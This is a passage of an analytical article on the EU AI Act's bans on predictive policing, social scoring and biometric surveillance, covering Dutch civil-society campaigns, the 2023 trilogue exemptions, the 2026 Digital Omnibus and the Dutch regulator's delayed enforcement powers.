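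Benaissa and Bits of Freedom also argue that police records on people who are not suspects should not count as the facts that the exemption requires. Their example is the codes that Dutch police attach to people in connection with terrorism, extremism and radicalisation. Officers see these codes during identity checks, although the authorities consider most of the records not worth investigating. The objection is a good one, because a record proves only that an officer wrote something down. If records were enough for the exemption, the police could exempt their own systems by keeping more of them.

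The submission is less convincing on token human involvement. Amnesty and Bits of Freedom feared that an authority would have an official approve each score and then claim that the decision was not based "solely" on profiling. They cited the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a risk score can itself be an automated decision if the later decision depends mainly on it. But that case concerned the GDPR, where "solely" refers to decisions taken without a human, while in Article 5(1)(d) it refers to what the risk assessment is based on. An official who merely approves the score adds nothing to that basis. Approval does not trigger the exemption either, because the exemption requires an assessment that is already based on facts. The wording therefore protects against rubber-stamping better than they assumed, but it is weaker against an authority that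 adds a few facts about past conduct to the profile.

Amnesty and Bits of Freedom also wanted the ban to cover administrative law, because authorities increasingly deal with suspected wrongdoing outside the criminal courts, where people have fewer safeguards. They warned that definitions should not prevent action against rule-based systems. Their example was DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which used a risk profile from 2012 to June 2023 to select students for home visits to check for misuse of the grant for those living away from home. Amnesty found that this discriminated by race and by social and economic status. The profile was supposedly rule-based, and if it only executed rules written by staff, the AI Act's preamble means that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) cannot act against it under the Act. Amnesty and Bits of Freedom argued that a discriminatory system is unlawful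 anyway and that the AP should act against it under other laws.

Top400 shows how much depends on these interpretations:

| Condition | Top400 |
|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Doubtful, if officials only apply a fixed list of criteria |
| It assesses individuals | Yes, it produces a list of 400 people |
| It predicts criminal offences | Yes, on Benaissa's description |
| It relies solely on profiling or personal traits | Changes of school fit; the city could argue that suspicions of involvement in crime are something more |
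| The exemption for human assessments does not apply | Probably met, because the list is about future offences and needs no facts linked to a particular crime |

Top400 comes close to what the ban describes, but it may well be legal under the AI Act, mainly because a simple list may not count as AI. A city that replaced the list with a self-learning model would run a greater legal risk, even if the model selected the same children. No enforcement had been announced by early 2026, so these questions were still open.

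### Social scoring

In their 2021 letter for Bits of Freedom, Benaissa and Houwing asked for the ban on social scoring to apply to both governments and companies. The draft law covered only public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and only ratings of people's "trustworthiness". The final law drops both limits, so Article 5(1)(c) also applies to banks, insurers and landlords.

It did not get an unconditional ban. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment of at least one of these kinds:

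- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated;
- treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

A landlord might use software to rate prospective tenants. If it marks a woman down for her social media posts, the ban probably applies, because the data come from an unrelated context. But if she left her last two flats without paying the rent, that context is related, and refusing her for it is hardly disproportionate. Without the two conditions, the ban would cover both cases, along with ordinary credit scores. The objection in the letter, however, covered any score that penalises people for departing from a norm, and because of the word "unjustified", a regulator or court will have to decide which norms scores may be used to enforce.

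The Commission's guidelines give an example of a prohibited system for detecting tax fraud. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom say the system resembles the childcare benefits model and that the Commission considers it prohibited both as social scoring and as crime prediction. They cite the example as proof that Article 5(1)(d) applies beyond criminal law.

For a system like the childcare model, the ban on social scoring may be more useful than the ban on predictive policing. The submission describes the model both as an attempt to predict fraud and as a way to estimate the risk of errors in applications. A tax authority could try to escape Article 5(1)(d) by insisting that it was only looking for errors, which are not crimes. Article 5(1)(c) does not require a crime, so it would still apply if the authority treated parents worse without justification because of a score based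 on, say, their nationality.

### The Dutch debate in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie called on the Dutch government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit its further spread. It defined such profiling as selecting and categorising people by shared characteristics or behaviour derived from data. This definition covers far more than Article 5, since it applies whether or not the system counts as AI, whether it looks for crimes or mistakes, and whether or not an official takes the final decision. It would include both DUO's profile and Top400. According to a July letter to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate, the commission advised that if the government continues profiling, it should have to show that the profiling is suitable and effective and does not discriminate, directly or indirectly.

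On 3 June, Bits of Freedom published an article with a similar demand, Benaissa and Dallinga's *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* ("The government must stop using profiling algorithms") (2026). The commission's final report repeated the call on 8 June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). Two days later, the MP Beckerman proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling. Amnesty International wanted a legal ban on risk profiling by governments, and an immediate halt until there was one. It argued in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) that governments adopt such systems without checking whether they are necessary, partly because they assume that technology is objective and neutral.

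In *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), dated 2 July, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, called the final report valuable but made no commitment on the profiling advice, which he said the cabinet would address in its response to the report. He could not yet say when or in what form it would respond, and expected that answering all the recommendations would take some time.

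Later that month Dallinga invited people who had experienced discrimination or digital profiling by the government to a workshop in Amsterdam. According to Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), participants would map the consequences in text, drawings or fabric, and Bits of Freedom would collect the maps in an atlas and use them to press the government to stop.

Ending the use of a system may take more than switching off its software. Bits of Freedom's *Only social algorithms in the social domain* (2025) describes how the authorities disabled the Risk Analysis Model, an earlier anti-fraud tool, just before the GDPR took effect but left parts of its information available to staff.

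Some members of parliament want the police to use more AI. In November 2026, during the debate on the justice budget, Mathlouti and Struijs asked which AI applications the police already use and how they could scale them up (*Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen*, 2026).

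## Exceptions that cut across the bans, and the verdict on the final text

When Benaissa spoke to CIVICUS in 2023, the European Parliament had already voted on the AI Act. The trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text, was still to finish. She counted these as the campaign's achievements so far:

- a ban on both live and later biometric identification;
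- better wording of the bans;
- mandatory assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights;
- more rights to transparency, accountability and redress;
- a mandatory database of AI systems.

All this was in Parliament's negotiating position and was not yet law. Benaissa said there was still work to do, including on limits to surveillance by police, migration and national security authorities.

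### How the December deal changed the list

The Council wanted to give police and migration authorities more freedom. Its position would have excluded national security from the law and let these authorities keep their high-risk systems out of the public database. In September 2023, Bits of Freedom and more than a hundred other signatories published a joint statement, Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, calling on Parliament to reject these proposals.

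The negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had left the bans and national security until the last day. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe headlined its report on that day "Victory for the EU Council on security issues" and wrote that member states had obtained numerous exemptions. Parliament had done better earlier in the week, on the rules for general-purpose models.

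The first item on Benaissa's list suffered most. The ban on live identification acquired its exceptions for the police, and later identification became a high-risk use that the police may make under conditions. The assessments, the database and the redress rights survived in a weaker form. A coalition of civil society groups set out the weaknesses in April 2024, in AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), which names Benaissa as one of its contributors:

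- Organisations that have to assess a high-risk system must list the risks and say what they will do if these materialise. They have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable, or to prevent them. Late in the talks, negotiators also dropped a requirement to consult outside groups.
- Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies need not.
- People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision, but the coalition doubted that regulators would be able to enforce much.

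Providers can also decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, which the coalition blamed on industry lobbying. The impact assessments do not start until December 2027, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026).

### National security

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act, whether a public authority or a company runs them. The police exceptions for live facial recognition come with conditions, but an intelligence service would need no authorisation under the Act to scan every face in Amsterdam's central station. If it lent the same system to the police to look for a robber, the Act would apply, because under the preamble a system loses the exemption once someone uses it for law enforcement.

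According to the preamble, the exclusion exists because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and because security services have particular operational needs and their own national rules. The coalition replied that the treaties do not justify a blanket exemption, and that under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, governments have to justify such exceptions case by case. It also saw no clear national procedures for checking whether the threat a government invokes is real.

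The argument from national responsibility is the better of the two official reasons, and the coalition did not name the judgments it relied on. But this argument only explains why the EU left the rules to the member states. A government that accepts the case against social scoring could still apply the same ban to its own intelligence service, and nothing in the AI Act prevents this. The operational argument justifies less, because although a service may need to hide which systems it uses, it can still obey a ban, and a court or watchdog can check in secret whether it does.

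### Migration and border control

No article exempts migration authorities from the bans as a whole. The coalition nevertheless wrote that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration. This goes too far, since the bans on social scoring and on inferring race or religion from biometric data have no exception for migration control. But several other bans miss much of what happens at a border:

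- The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education.
- The ban on live identification covers only publicly accessible spaces, and the preamble does not count border control areas among them.
- The ban on crime prediction does not cover a system that estimates whether a visa applicant will overstay, unless overstaying is a crime in that country.

The AI Act classifies many migration systems as high-risk instead of banning them. According to the preamble, this is because they affect people who are often particularly vulnerable and who depend on the authorities' decisions. Lawmakers banned emotion recognition in the workplace for similar reasons, but did not extend that ban to asylum centres. According to the coalition, the high-risk list also omits some systems, such as fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration so that authorities can stop people on the way.

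Article 111 also gives AI in the EU's large migration and security databases until 2030 to comply. These include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System. The preamble justifies such transition periods as a way to provide legal certainty and avoid disruption. The coalition feared that this use of surveillance technology would become normal by 2030. But the transition rules for older systems do not cover prohibited practices, as the Dutch parliamentary committee on fundamental rights (Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing) pointed out in April 2026. The coalition was therefore wrong to suggest that the AI Act does not apply to these systems at all until 2030.

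### The closed register

Under Article 49(4), high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database, with less information about each. The authorities also do not have to publish a summary of their impact assessments. People may therefore never learn that an authority used such a system on them, which makes it hard to use their right to complain.

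Elsewhere, the AI Act protects "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, and the closed register presumably reflects the same concern. The concern is reasonable, since a smuggler who knows which travel patterns raise a border system's score can change his route. But it only justifies hiding the indicators. A public entry could still give the system's name, its purpose and the authority that uses it. Bits of Freedom had to know that the police's CATCH database existed before it could ask what searches of it had achieved.

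### Exports

The final AI Act does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad that it may not sell at home, because the law regulates what companies sell and authorities use within the EU. Article 2(1) of Parliament's position would have prohibited such exports. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International accused the EU of double standards, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

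Governments can reasonably differ on whether to allow some products, and each country should decide on those for itself. But the Commission justified the bans by saying that these practices violate fundamental rights, which people outside Europe have too. The EU already bans exports of equipment that has no practical use other than torture or execution, so an export ban on these systems would not have been new in principle.

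### Do these authorities need stricter rules?

The September 2023 statement argued that the Council had things the wrong way round. Police, migration and security authorities influence who can move freely, who goes to prison and who gets asylum. Mistakes in these areas therefore do people more harm than in most others, and the imbalance of power makes them harder to contest. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom made a similar argument about administrative law in their April 2025 submission.

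Governments can reply that missing a threat also does more harm here than elsewhere. That is true, and it is a reason to let the authorities use some of these systems, but it is a poor reason to check those systems less, because an unreliable system misses threats too.

Suppose a border force scans a million travellers, twenty of whom are wanted, and its software wrongly flags one traveller in a thousand. Officers will stop about 1,000 innocent people, fifty for every wanted person. Someone ought to check whether most of these innocent people come from the same few countries. A regulator with access to the closed register could check, but a journalist or researcher would first have to discover that the system existed.

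The statement also claims that discrimination is so ingrained in the data that all such systems will reinforce it. That claim is too sweeping, but the argument about the harm mistakes cause does not depend on it.

### Narrow exceptions or a law full of holes?

The negotiators defended the deal by arguing that the exceptions were narrow and supervised. In its press release of December 2023, the European Parliament stressed that police would need prior judicial authorisation to use biometric identification and could use it only for strictly defined lists of crimes. Dragos Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the law offered strong safeguards against abuses of technology by public authorities. The liberal MEP Svenja Hahn went further in Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023): "We succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance."

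The Reclaim Your Face campaign argued the opposite in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, saying that the law would leave most of this surveillance legal and would, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for its use. The two sides probably mean different things by "mass surveillance". If the police search a crowd for one suspect with a court's permission, Hahn can call the search targeted, while the campaign can point out that the cameras scan everybody.

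The negotiators' defence holds up fairly well for live identification but is much weaker for later identification. According to the press release, the police would use later identification only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but the final law allows it for any criminal offence. The MEP Patrick Breyer pointed out the change before the final votes and called the result a path to mass surveillance in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. The defence does not cover national security at all, because the Act provides no supervision there and the press release did not mention the subject.

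In its April 2024 comparison, the coalition called the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU was prepared to draw red lines. It also welcomed accessibility requirements for high-risk systems and a duty on providers of large general-purpose models to document their energy use. But its main fear was that loopholes in the bans would legitimise some forms of surveillance.

EDRi's Ella Jakubowska made a similar assessment for Reclaim Your Face in May 2024. She called the bans on biometric surveillance "full of holes" and the law a step towards legalising live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed. But she valued the EU's new acceptance that some AI has to be banned, a principle industry and conservative lawmakers had opposed. She also saw a chance to keep the loopholes out of national law.

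"Legalising" is a little strong, since the police still need a national law before they can use live identification. But a government that wants such a law can now copy the EU's list of acceptable purposes. How far the critics were right will depend largely on how many governments do so.

Bits of Freedom published its own first reaction on 9 December 2023, under a title that translates as "The AI Act is here, but we are sceptical". Its later verdict was milder than the coalition's. In *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* (2025), which has no named author, the organisation wrote that predictive policing, social scoring and biometric identification in public spaces were now prohibited, "at least in principle", but with more exceptions than it would prefer.

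### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In the same article, Bits of Freedom reported that it had joined EDRi in urging the Commission to keep to the original timetable, and that the Commission had confirmed in July 2025 that there would be no delay. But in November the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, a package meant to reduce the administrative burden of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council adopted the package on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

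Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the Omnibus added to Article 5 the ban on intimate images made without consent, as point (ba), and one on child sexual abuse material, as point (bb). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both have applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for the older bans.

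The parliamentary committee on fundamental rights had criticised another part of the proposal, warning that a later start might encourage companies to sell high-risk systems before the deadline. Most such systems already on the market when the rules start to apply never have to comply unless their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more of them.

### Enforcement in the Netherlands

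The AI Act's provisions on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the original bans. The Dutch government did not decide who would enforce the bans until the following spring. In a letter of 20 April 2026, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs proposed to make the AP responsible for all the bans, except that the financial markets regulator AFM would handle manipulation and exploitation by financial firms.

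The AP will get its formal powers only when parliament passes an implementing law. The cabinet wrote that it had accepted this delay to design the system carefully. The law will not arrive until 2027, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026), which draws on reporting by RTL Nieuws. So for at least the first two years of the bans, no Dutch regulator can fine anyone for breaching them.

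The bans are binding in the meantime because an EU regulation applies directly, and in principle people can rely on them in court. The AP can also act under the GDPR when a system processes personal data unlawfully, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the largest technology companies. But a victim who goes to court has to find out about the system, pay a lawyer and gather the evidence, much the same burden that Benaissa and Houwing objected to in 2021.

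The ban on intimate images shows the harm caused by the delay. Offlimits, the Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, received ten times as many reports of AI-generated nude images in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2023. Two days after the ban took effect, Bos (2026) reported in *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* that enforcement was faltering.

Even with its new powers, the AP will have few people for the work. It wants to assign 31 staff to AI supervision in 2027, including lawyers, managers and communications staff, and expects about 150,000 AI systems to be in use in the Netherlands by then. Most of those will be neither prohibited nor high-risk, so the ratio overstates the workload, but someone still has to find the ones that are. The AP estimates that the supervision will cost around €10 million in 2027, rising to €28 million in 2031, and the funding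 was not settled at the start of December 2026. Its total budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). If the AP had to pay for AI supervision out of that, it would lose more than a sixth of the money for its other work.
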